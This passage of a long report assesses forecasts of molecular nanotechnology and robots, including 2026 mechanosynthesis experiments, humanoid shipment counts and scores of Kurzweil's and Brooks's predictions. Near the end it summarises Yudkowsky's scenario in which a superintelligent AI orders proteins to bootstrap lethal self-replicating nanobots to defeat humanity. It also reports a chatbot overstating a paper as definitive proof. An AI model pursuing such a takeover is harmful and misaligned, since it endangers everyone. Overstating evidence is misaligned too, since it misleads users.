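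Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more firmly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule could attach to the surface in fewer ways. The new tool never left its carbon behind, and it removed a silicon atom in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. The true failure rate at 77 kelvin could still be almost 4%, by the statistical method the team uses elsewhere in the paper. Working at the higher temperature is useful because liquid nitrogen can maintain it and is much cheaper than liquid helium.

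With this tool the team cut an L-shaped pit by removing about ten silicon atoms in sequence. In another case, one step left a stray silicon atom on the surface, and the team removed it with another. This is a primitive form of error correction, which any larger structure would need.

The results also bear on Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection, that a tool could not release what it carried. Future Timeline (2026), a website about future technology, explains that the carbon is part of the tool until pulling the tool back breaks it off, so the tool never has to release a loose atom. For these reactions, stickiness was a design problem, and swapping one atom and shortening the legs was enough to change the outcome. But the 54% result partly supports Smalley's objection. The first tool often did the wrong thing, theory could not predict how often, and every new reaction may need its own redesign.

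### Does this meet Moriarty's test?

The experiments meet much of the standard Moriarty set in 2005. Mechanical force drives the transfer, the working end is a known molecule, and the operator can return to the same spot with another tool. The 93% success rate is far above the 20% in Freitas and Merkle's simulation of placing carbon pairs, although that simulation used a different tool and a diamond surface.

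The process is not yet fully mechanical. The team uses a voltage to remove the iodine cap, and in the May experiments it also used voltage pulses to remove the hydrogen, although Barrera and colleagues had shown that a tool could do that mechanically. Nobody has reloaded a tool either. Each molecule delivers one pair of carbon atoms, and then the operator has to find another molecule.

A short carbon chain lying across a silicon surface is not a piece of diamond, though the methods may carry over to diamond because it has the same crystal structure as silicon.

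### Who did the work, and who paid

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who spent more than two decades arguing that mechanosynthesis was possible, co-wrote all three papers, so the work did not come from neutral chemists who happened upon Drexler's idea. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, their co-author Damian Allis joined Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, alongside two of the best-known advocates of diamond-based nanotechnology. Canadian Bank Note Company, a security printer, bought the firm in 2017 and turned it into CBN Nano Technologies. The parent company and the Canadian government's Strategic Innovation Fund paid for the experiments.

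Outsiders saw little of this work for years. The team filed patent applications instead of publishing journal articles, according to Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a team member's post announcing the group's first experimental paper. Anyone who judged the field by its publications in 2020 would therefore have underestimated it, and the same could be true now.

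Blue and colleagues' involvement with the company is a reason for some caution about the results, though not for dismissing them. They declare that the company has filed patents on the work and wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing. They also treat the data as company property and release it only on request. All the success rates come from one company's laboratory, so the obvious next check is for another group to build an inverted microscope and repeat the experiments.

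### From 18 atoms to a kilogram

If each step succeeds 93% of the time and one failure ruins the product, the chance that n steps all succeed is 0.93ⁿ. That is 48% for ten steps and 0.07%, or about one in 1,400, for 100 steps. Multiplying the rates in the table gives slightly better odds for small structures, with about a 70% chance of making two four-carbon chains side by side without a mistake.

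Useful machines need far more steps than this. The replicating device in Freitas and Merkle's book has about a billion atoms, so building it two atoms at a time would take 500 million steps. For an even chance of building one without a flaw, the failure rate could be no higher than about one in 700 million steps. The current rate is about one in 15, some 50 million times too high.

That comparison is too harsh if the builder can find and repair mistakes. If it could repair nine out of ten failures, the effective failure rate would fall from 7% to 0.7% per step, and a 100-step structure would succeed about half the time. The inverted microscope is well suited to this because the operator can inspect the site after each step. But a factory making a million placements a second could not stop to take a picture after each one.

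Speed is a separate problem that perfect accuracy would not solve. A kilogram of diamond amounts to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ carbon pairs. Suppose a microscope could place one pair every minute, including all the imaging:

- One microscope would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ years to make a kilogram, which is more than three billion times the age of the universe.
- To finish in a day, a factory would need about 1.7 × 10²² microscopes.

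A nanofactory needs far better accuracy, much greater speed, and machines small and cheap enough to run in enormous numbers. The 2026 papers report real progress on accuracy but hardly address the other two. Some of the operator's work could be automated. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in the United States, has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Such a system could work without tiring, but it would still be using only one microscope.

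The single-use tools also waste material. Each weighs about 20 times as much as the two carbon atoms it delivers, so making a kilogram of product would use up about 20 kilograms of specially synthesised molecules. Reloading the tools would avoid most of that waste, which is one reason Moriarty was right to include reloading in his test.

### What outsiders made of it

Early reactions came mostly from enthusiasts and the technology press, and they were measured. Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, wrote on the engineering site Hackaday that the work was another step towards advanced nanotechnology but not yet a molecular assembler. gene-h (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon* on the forum Hacker News, called it "a very, very basic demonstration" that was still important because so many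 people had doubted the process could work at all. Another user there expected practical applications to be more than a decade away and pointed out that making material in bulk would take billions of these processes running at once.

A user in that thread posting as "jeremybarton", the name of one of the co-authors, considered the basic scientific question settled and thought the next one was how to get "LOTS of manipulators". He admitted that people are not very good at building those. He suggested either using the new technique to make manipulators that copy themselves, or starting with less capable ones made from proteins, DNA or nanoscale electronics. So even a strong supporter of the work regards mass production as an unsolved problem.

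Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* gives the fullest outside assessment. It comes from the cryonics movement, which preserves people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. That technology would probably have to repair cells molecule by molecule, so the movement has a strong interest in good news. The article nevertheless says that the experiments "do not constitute a molecular assembler". It concludes that they support Drexler's claim, against Smalley, that chemistry permits this kind of positional control. It then lists what is missing: more kinds of reaction, reloadable tools, automatic error correction, many tools working in parallel, and independent replication. Both conclusions seem right, provided the first is limited to the few reactions that the team has tested.

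Others were less restrained. In a mailing-list thread titled *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, one participant worried that they had been carried away and asked Google's chatbot Gemini for a second opinion. Its reply was even more enthusiastic, calling the paper "definitive, repeatable empirical proof". The team has repeated the reaction, but no one outside the company has reported doing so.

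### Hydrogen lithography on silicon

The best-established way of placing single atoms in a solid is hydrogen lithography. An operator covers silicon with hydrogen, removes selected hydrogen atoms with a microscope tip, and lets in a gas such as phosphine, which contains phosphorus. The gas reacts only where the silicon is bare. The operator then grows more silicon on top, burying the phosphorus atoms in place.

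Researchers first placed individual phosphorus atoms this way in 2003, according to *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (Schofield, Fisher and colleagues, 2025). They have since made transistors whose working part is a single atom, and basic components for quantum computers. Arsenic may work better than phosphorus, because about 97% of attempts to place an arsenic atom in the crystal succeed.

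Government laboratories such as Sandia and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology contributed to the roadmap, as did companies such as Silicon Quantum Computing in Australia and Zyvex Labs in Texas. Most of them want a quantum computer, which could be valuable even if each chip contained only a few precisely placed atoms. That gives hydrogen lithography the kind of paying customer that mechanosynthesis has never had.

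This method is also much more limited than Drexler's proposal. The operator decides where the gas can react, but the gas molecules arrive at random angles. Barrera and colleagues note that the method has achieved atomic precision with only a few elements. The result is a silicon crystal with a few foreign atoms in it. Schofield and colleagues list writing speed, throughput, tip positioning and tip reliability as the main obstacles to larger systems. Some groups are trying to remove hydrogen with extreme ultraviolet light, which covers a large area at once, but they would still need a microscope tip wherever a device requires atomic precision.

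### DNA and designed proteins

DNA nanotechnology has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to CBN's method. In DNA origami, a researcher mixes one long strand of DNA with many short ones, each designed to stick to particular parts of the long strand. As the mixture cools, the short strands fold the long one into a chosen shape, and billions of copies form in a single drop. Making many copies in parallel, the hardest problem for CBN's method, therefore takes almost no extra work.

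Recent work has concentrated on making these structures larger and producing them faster and more reliably. MNT Weekly Delta (2026), an unsigned news digest on molecular nanotechnology, lists design rules from the University of Texas at Austin for quicker folding with higher yields, and a computational method for designing DNA structures about a micrometre across. The previous day's issue mentions arrays of DNA "nanorobots" that can change their arrangement, reported in *Science Robotics* in November 2025.

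But DNA is soft, and the structures normally form in water. Researchers can use them to hold other molecules a few nanometres apart, which is useful for sensors and drug delivery, but that distance is many times the length of a chemical bond. DNA origami also fails Open Philanthropy's test for atomically precise manufacturing, and the 2026 carbon structures fall much further short of it.

Proteins come closer to the machines that Drexler first imagined, since cells already use them to carry out precise chemistry. Designing a new protein used to be extremely hard because it meant finding a sequence of amino acids that would fold into the right shape. AI has made this much easier, and David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. The same digest reports that Skape Bio, a new company, will commercialise small proteins from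 Baker's institute that act on a large family of cell-surface receptors. These proteins have commercial appeal because many existing medicines target the same receptors.

Protein design is therefore well funded, but mainly by people who want medicines. Drug companies have little reason to fund the programmable building machine that Drexler's route starts from, and nobody has made one yet.

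## How well have the dated forecasts held up?

Most forecasts whose dates have passed were too early. Every expired forecast of molecular nanotechnology missed, and robots that can use their hands are at least 16 years behind Moravec's schedule. Kurzweil did better, especially on software, but it is hard to say by how much because people scoring the same book have put his success rate at anything from 10–20% to 94%.

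### Moravec's robots in 2026

Moravec described each generation of robots in enough detail that his forecasts can be checked. The first, due by 2010, would be roughly the size and shape of a person. It would climb stairs, cross rough ground safely, and find and handle most everyday objects. It would not learn as it worked, but its owner could load programs for cleaning the house, cooking particular gourmet meals or tuning certain cars. Moravec thought engineers could settle on a practical design in the 1990s, because laboratories already had all the components.

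Nobody sells such a machine. Ordinary phones passed 1,000 MIPS years ago, so a lack of computing power is not the reason. Companies do sell machines with some of the same abilities, such as vacuum cleaners that map a house and vehicles that carry goods around a warehouse. These navigate well but do very little handling of objects.

| Generation | What it should do | Closest match in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
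| First, 2000–2010 | Climb stairs, handle most everyday objects, run many different programs | Robots navigate buildings well, but none on sale can handle most everyday objects |
| Second, 2010–2020 | Learn on the job by trial and error, perhaps become the largest industry on Earth | Most learning takes place before delivery, and the industry is still small |
| Third, 2020–2030 | Rehearse tasks in simulation, copy a task after watching it | Developers train robots to walk and dance in simulation, and robots can copy some tasks after many demonstrations |
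| Fourth, 2030–2040 | Understand language, reason, accept goals such as "earn a living" | Software without a body does much of this, but robots can't carry out most of the resulting plans |

Moravec's robot generations have not arrived in order. He expected reasoning programs to develop separately from robots, to be "quite superhuman" by about 2033, and to join them in the fourth generation. Reasoning programs are ahead of that schedule, while robots still lack the manual skills he expected from the first generation. In one of his examples, a person tells a fourth-generation robot that the water is running in the bathtub, and the robot infers that the tub will overflow and goes to turn off the tap. In 2026 that inference is easy, but getting through a cluttered house and turning an unfamiliar tap are still difficult.

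### What robots do for a living

Robots are common, but most do one job in one place. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, counted 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than the year before. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China installed 354,000 of them, mostly to make electronics, cars, metal goods and machinery.

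An industrial robot, under the definition IFR uses, is a reprogrammable manipulator that moves in at least three axes. It doesn't have to see or learn, and most repeat fixed motions on parts that arrive in a known position. Moravec described such robots in 1993, when they were already welding and painting cars, and hoped his universal robots would replace them.

Robots have become much cheaper. IFR's *top 5 global robotics trends 2026* puts the value of a year's installations at a record $16.7 billion. That is about $31,000 for each of the 542,000 robots that factories installed in 2024, so Moravec was right that robots would stop costing as much as houses. But $16.7 billion is less than 2% of what companies now spend each year on AI equipment and buildings, so robotics is far from being the largest industry on Earth.

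Most robots outside factories are also specialised. According to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026), companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, up 24%, and nearly half of them moved goods. Consumers bought close to 20 million robots in 2024, according to Industrial Meeting's *professional service robot sales reached 200000 units in 2024*. Many of these robots clean floors, a job that a low, wheeled machine can do without hands.

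Driverless taxis are probably the most capable robots that the public can use, and even they need human help. On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some stopped to request confirmation from remote staff that it was safe to go. A backlog of requests built up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, adds that Waymo pays gig workers about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

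### How many humanoids?

Humanoid robots are the closest thing to Moravec's universal robot, and makers are producing them much faster than before. Nobody agrees on how many. These are the competing counts for the first half of 2026:

- **19,100 worldwide**, from the research firm Smart Analytics Global.
- **More than 22,000 worldwide**, from Counterpoint Research.
- **Nearly 25,000 worldwide**, from the research firm IDC.
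- **More than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone**, from a Chinese industry alliance.
- **More than 40,000 from China alone**, from another Chinese industry body.

IDC's figure comes from Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three of the others. The highest count is more than twice the lowest, perhaps because only some of the counts include robots with wheels or a fixed base. Industry bodies also have a reason to prefer large numbers.

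All the counts show production growing very fast. IDC's total was up 432% from the first half of 2025, which implies that makers shipped only about 4,700 humanoids in that period. Factories still install roughly twelve ordinary industrial robots for every humanoid shipped.

It is harder to find out what the humanoids do once they arrive. According to an industry report described by Tao and Zhang (2026) in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, the sector has moved past small trials into routine use. Part of the report's evidence is the shipment figure itself, which can't show whether the robots are working or standing in showrooms. A day later, Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, gave the same figure but wrote that makers were putting robots to work on trial factory lines. Better evidence would be how many hours humanoids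 work and how often a person has to step in.

### The case for rapid progress

Optimists point to a change in how engineers program robots. Moravec expected programmers to assemble separate modules for recognising, grasping and moving each kind of object. Many companies now train a single neural network, often called a vision-language-action model, on recordings of people doing tasks or steering robots by remote control. The network takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cups in the sink", and outputs the arm's movements.

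Networks are attractive because they may cope with objects and rooms that nobody programmed them for. In 2025 Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco, reported that its wheeled robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they often made mistakes. Larger language models trained on more text became more capable in ways that surprised most experts, and optimists expect something similar in robotics.

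Mass production could help with this, because every robot in use can collect training data. It should also make the hardware cheaper, as it did for industrial arms.

Some of the resulting forecasts are extreme. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid robot company who expects humanoid robots to be in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. To meet that forecast, makers would have to keep increasing output fivefold every year until then and send nearly every robot to an American home. Brooks writes that no technology has ever spread nearly that fast.

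### Touch, dexterity and missing data

Brooks is an unusually well-informed sceptic. He began building humanoids at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1992, and his company Rethink Robotics later sold thousands of robots with humanlike upper bodies to factories. He also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He has a commercial interest too, since his current company makes warehouse robots that aren't humanoid.

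Brooks's main forecast is that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He thinks companies are collecting the wrong data and training their robots to learn the wrong thing. Much of the problem is touch. A video of someone buttoning a shirt shows how the fingers move but not how hard they press or when the cloth starts to slip, and people rely heavily on those sensations. He is confident about these points for the next ten years, but less sure of his suggestion that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

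He also lists what humanoid companies had not shown by the start of 2026. Their robots usually pinched objects slowly between two fingertips. He had seen no robot feel for an object out of sight, or move several small objects around in one hand, as people do with coins. The companies' videos showed robots working on their own, but in live demonstrations a person steered the robot remotely whenever it handled something.

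Parts of the list were too sweeping. Brooks wrote, for example, that humanoids could not get up after a fall, but several makers had already shown theirs doing so. But his broader assessment had support within the industry. He quotes a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report in which Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said his company was still trying to work out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work".

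Two-legged robots are also hard to make safe. A standard industrial robot has a red button that cuts power to its motors, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone. Lighter robots are less dangerous, but they can't support an elderly person getting out of bed, and care of the elderly is one of the main reasons people give for wanting humanoids.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that robots have far too little training data. A person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and no one has a comparable record of robot movements. He suggested first using conventional engineering to make robots useful, then letting them collect data as they work.

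Goldberg's figure also shows why the optimists care about production. If the 25,000 humanoids in IDC's count recorded their movements around the clock, they would collect 100,000 years of data in four years. The comparison is crude, because an hour of reading and an hour of folding towels don't teach the same amount. It also assumes that the robots do varied work and record what they touch. Brooks doubts that they are collecting the right data.

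Brooks had not changed his mind by the middle of 2026. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he wrote that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot that could get around an ordinary home with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps. He had also seen no plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house, and no reliable demonstration of any single task in caring for the elderly. His home test is demanding, since a wheeled robot that tidies a kitchen would fail it if it couldn't climb steps. But Moravec expected robots to manage the steps in people's homes by 2010.

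The sceptics are right about the robots of 2026. Their forecast for 2036 is less certain, because it assumes that ten years of much greater spending and data collection will not solve the problem of touch. Brooks himself says dexterity "may improve markedly" by then but still be far worse than a person's.

### How good is Brooks's own record?

Brooks has published dated predictions since 1 January 2018 and scores them every year. He concludes that they have held up well and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. For example, he expected a conversational agent with a long memory to be in use by 2025, but in 2026 he judged that nobody had quite built one.

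But his format makes success easier. Most predictions that something will not happen before a given year come true automatically if it never happens. In 2018 he wrote that robots would not be helping elderly people with a range of physical tasks before 2028. He marked this correct early, in 2026, and he thinks the real date is "much, much further away". A good score on such predictions shows that he was not too pessimistic, but not that he can predict when something will arrive.

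He had one notable success, also with a prediction that set a latest date. He expected the next big thing in AI to emerge between 2023 and 2027 from ideas that researchers had already published. Language models fit this description well, but he admits he had no idea they would be the next big thing.

### Kurzweil scores himself

The best-known success rate in this field, 86%, comes from Kurzweil himself. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he wrote in the 1990s. He judged 115 (78%) entirely correct, 12 (8%) "essentially correct", 17 (12%) partially correct and 3 (2%) wrong. The 86% combines the first two groups.

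Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two. He argued that the book gave its dates by decade, and that his critics had said such things were decades or centuries away. As an example, he cited a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be taken for a human in conversation. If one passed in 2033, Kapor would win, but Kurzweil thought his own view of the future would still have been essentially right. This is a fair reply to people who said it would never happen, but it is less useful to anyone who has to plan around the date.

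The bigger problem is how generously Kurzweil read his own words:

- **Computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry".** He marked this correct, citing music players worn as pins and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets.
- **Most portable computers would lack keyboards.** He marked this correct by counting cameras and music players as portable computers.
- **People would commonly use telephones that translate speech.** He noted that no such product was on sale in June 2009 but defended the prediction because translation apps were popular by December.
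- **Three-dimensional chips would be in common use.** He defended this too, though he also quoted analysts who expected the main type to reach only 6% of the chip market by 2015.

Even the number of predictions is uncertain. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* calls scoring Kurzweil "a difficult and contentious exercise". It reproduces an earlier count in which he divided the same book into 108 predictions and judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94% in total.

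### Armstrong's volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted a score from people other than Kurzweil. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) first rated ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. He then divided the book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle.

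Nine volunteers rated Kurzweil's statements, and one of them assessed all 172. The group rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, rated 30% true and 57% false. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the same book's forecasts for 2019, this time with 34 volunteers who gave 3,078 individual ratings of 105 statements. The results were considerably worse. About a quarter of the ratings were true or weakly true, and about half were plain "false". The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, and they rated all five false. Most of these described virtual reality, such as a fully convincing sense of touch at a distance. The statement they found most accurate was that a human underclass would still exist.

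| Scorer | Forecasts for | Predictions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | Up to 6% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, plus 12% partly right |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | About 24% | About 65% |

### Why the scores differ so much

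Kurzweil's allowance of an extra year or two explains only a small part of the gap between his score and the volunteers'. If he had counted every "essentially correct" prediction as wrong, his score would have fallen from 86% to 78%, still far above the volunteers' 42%.

Most of the gap probably comes from vague wording. "Common" can mean that most people use a thing or just that shops sell it, and Kurzweil usually chose the meaning that was easier to satisfy. Readers of Armstrong's results also pointed out that either side could have the facts wrong. The volunteers may not have known about some new products, and Kurzweil may have overestimated how widespread new products were.

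The score also depends on how the scorer divides up the text. Kurzweil predicted that "intelligent roads" would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer rated the first half false and the second half true. Counting the halves separately gives a score of 50%, although the true half predicted only that most local roads would not change. A reader who counted a prediction as true only if every part was basically right put Kurzweil's score at 10–20%.

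None of these percentages measures Kurzweil's skill, because nobody knows what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored. Armstrong noted that even 30% is far better than chance, but chance is an easy standard to beat because a random guess about the future is almost always wrong. A fairer test would have asked other people in 1999 which of the predictions they believed. The predictions also depend on one another, so a single correct belief about cheaper computers could account for dozens of correct predictions.

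The drop in accuracy between the forecasts for 2009 and those for 2019 is more informative, because volunteers scored both sets with similar methods. It suggests that Kurzweil's forecasts, like most people's, get less accurate further into the future. Armstrong suspected that most people's 1999 forecasts for 2019 would have been much worse than Kurzweil's.

He suggested checking the 2019 list again later. If Kurzweil is ten years early, most of it should be true by 2029. If everything takes twice as long as Kurzweil expects, it should be true by 2039. The same two corrections move Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI from 2029 to 2039 and 2059. This is only a rough guide, since Kurzweil's errors vary a great deal from one technology to another.

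### Predictions of human-level AI

Kurzweil is one forecaster, and an unusually confident one. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, compiled by researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, usually the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and labelled each forecaster an expert or a non-expert.

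The experts disagreed widely, with some of their dates fifty years apart. The most common forecast, that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, appeared in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had not detectably improved the predictions.

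They also tested a popular theory that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. The data didn't support this. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death.

Forecasting research may explain why the experts did poorly. People become good at prediction when they make similar forecasts repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive makes a single forecast and waits decades for the result.

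Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished fairly predictable progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress that needs a new insight, which isn't predictable. They objected to forecasts that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's speed, because such forecasts assume that no new insight is needed. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that had been open for over 150 years when they wrote. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem.

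The study is good evidence against putting much trust in any single expert's date. It is weaker evidence that the dates are wrong, because most of them were still in the future in 2012. A forecast of "about 20 years" made then points to the early 2030s, which no longer looks foolish. The failure of earlier 20-year forecasts doesn't show that later ones will fail.

### The expired nanotechnology dates

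The nanotechnology forecasts are easy to score because everyone agrees that no assembler or nanofactory exists. Drexler's dates of 2007 and 2015, Freitas and Merkle's 2014 to 2024, Kurzweil's 2025 and both of CRN's "almost certain" deadlines have all passed. Yudkowsky's forecast is the clearest failure because he put the odds at 95%. These misses are not independent, since most of the forecasters relied on Drexler's analysis. Phoenix's outer limit of 2032, Hall's 2030 or 2040 and Kurzweil's later forecast of the 2030s are still open.

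### Do the errors all run one way?

Nearly all the errors in this record are forecasts that set the date too early. This is partly unavoidable, because until a technology arrives, we can score only the forecasts whose dates have passed, and all of those were too early. A forecast of 2060 might be wrong by just as much, but nobody will know until the technology arrives.

A fairer test is to look at developments that have already happened, some of which came earlier than expected and others later. In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. He expected translating telephones by 2009, but they did not work well enough for ordinary conversation until the late 2010s. Language models arrived earlier than many sceptics expected. The evidence therefore doesn't show that everything takes longer than forecast, though nearly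 every forecast here about physical machines has been too optimistic about timing.

One reader of Armstrong's results noticed a similar split in Kurzweil's record. Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology, but his software forecasts were generally much better. His forecast that chips would use carbon nanotubes in 2019 was completely wrong. The speech recognition, live captions and machine translation he predicted did arrive, though some only just in time. This is an impression from reading the lists, not a count, but Moravec's record fits it. He was roughly right about computing power and too cautious about reasoning, but he expected capable robot hands far too early.

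Kurzweil's own theory gives a reason to expect this. In 2010 he wrote that the law of accelerating returns does not apply outside information technology, and gave razors with ever more blades as an example of something that is "not (yet) an information technology". His explanation was that storing or transmitting a bit takes almost no material. A developer can also copy a working program instantly and test thousands of changes overnight, while someone developing a robot hand has to build each version, wait for it to wear out or break something, and then build another.

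Physical technologies can still advance faster than forecast. Brooks did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket, which flew 46 times in its first eight years and more than 530 times in the next eight. But Falcon 9 was already a working rocket in 2018, so SpaceX could improve it and fly it more often. Robot makers don't yet have a dexterous hand to mass-produce, and nobody has built a molecular assembler.

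## Could advanced AI bring robots and nanotechnology much sooner?

Advanced AI could probably bring both technologies much sooner if it learned to do most of the work of scientists and engineers, though the case is stronger for robots than for molecular nanotechnology. Most people who still expect either technology soon now do so because of this argument. They expect AI to automate AI research first, become much more capable as a result, and then design robots, factories and perhaps molecular machines. On this view, the slow progress since the 1980s is a poor guide to the next decade, because humans did all the research.

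### How AI became the route to nanotechnology

In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted AI to come first because he feared a war fought with molecular machines. In his later writing, AI invents those machines itself. A reader quoted one such passage, already about ten years old, in the discussion of titotal's *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023). It runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI works out how to predict a protein's shape from its sequence.
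2. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, which send back proteins.
3. The proteins, once mixed, form an artificial ribosome that takes its instructions from sound waves.
4. The ribosome makes better machines, which make better ones still, until the AI has diamond-based nanotechnology.

This is Drexler's path from soft machines to stiff ones, with an AI doing the design. The online essay *Grey goo is unlikely* reproduces a more recent version, in which the final product is "diamondoid bacteria". These would copy themselves using sunlight and the elements in air, spread around the world, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer. Yudkowsky presented this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do.

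AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, largely accomplished the first step in 2020, and laboratories already sell DNA and proteins to order. Nobody has designed the artificial ribosome. This suggests that the third step is much harder than the first, though it doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had a far more capable AI in mind.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with him, relies less on any one way that a superintelligence might defeat people. They argue that people would lose to it as an amateur loses to a top chess program, even though nobody can predict the winning moves. If so, their warning would hold even if molecular nanotechnology failed. But their argument doesn't help predict when a nanofactory might be built, because a superintelligence might not need one.

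### Why research would come before robots

An AI that can do AI research can help build its successor, which can then do that research better. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how much progress the added research ability yields, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the researcher Tom Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the loop would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten years.

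Physical work should be automated later than office work. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, point out that companies have huge records of office work but few of manual work, and that robots have to deal with all kinds of real-world friction. Robots also take longer to produce in large numbers. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI as soon as it has trained one, but it would need years to build its first few million humanoid robots, even with a perfect design.

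### What AI could do by December 2026

AI had become very good at research done on a computer. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that by August AI was producing original proofs on long-open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Some of those proofs presumably needed new insights, and Armstrong and Sotala thought nobody could predict when such insights would come.

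The models were also so good at hacking that the US government temporarily put export controls on one of them, Claude Fable 5 from the AI company Anthropic, days after its release. Binder adds that language models could run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, though only by giving high-level instructions.

A computer can check a proof or test a program quickly and cheaply, but engineers have to make a new gearbox or molecular tool before they can test it. In late 2026 no robot on sale could handle most everyday objects, and in the best mechanosynthesis an operator still placed carbon atoms two at a time. The mathematics is therefore strong evidence that AI can speed up design, but only weak evidence that it can speed up construction.

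AI had gaps even in work done on a computer. Binder, who expects enormous change once AI can do all of people's cognitive work, wrote in August that current systems were "not close" to that. His attempts to automate his job had failed, and he compared the way Claude managed a small shop to a child running a lemonade stand.

### Stage one: people take instructions from AI

Davidson and Hadshar, who work at Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, call their essay a rough research note. They define an industrial explosion as very fast growth in physical production, driven by robot factories that build more and better robot factories. They divide the explosion into three stages, the first of which needs no new robots.

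In this stage AI has taken over the thinking, but people still do the physical work. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI watches and advises each of them. It also uses the recordings to improve whole factories, and it coordinates large projects by tracking everyone involved. The authors estimate the gain by multiplying three numbers:

- Individual workers become about twice as productive. Studies of mostly manual jobs suggest that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average.
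- Firms become about three times as productive, because the best-run firms already outproduce the average by roughly that much.
- The number of manual workers doubles as people who have lost office jobs move into physical work.

The product is 12, which they round to "about 10X". Their summary adds that this could happen within a few years.

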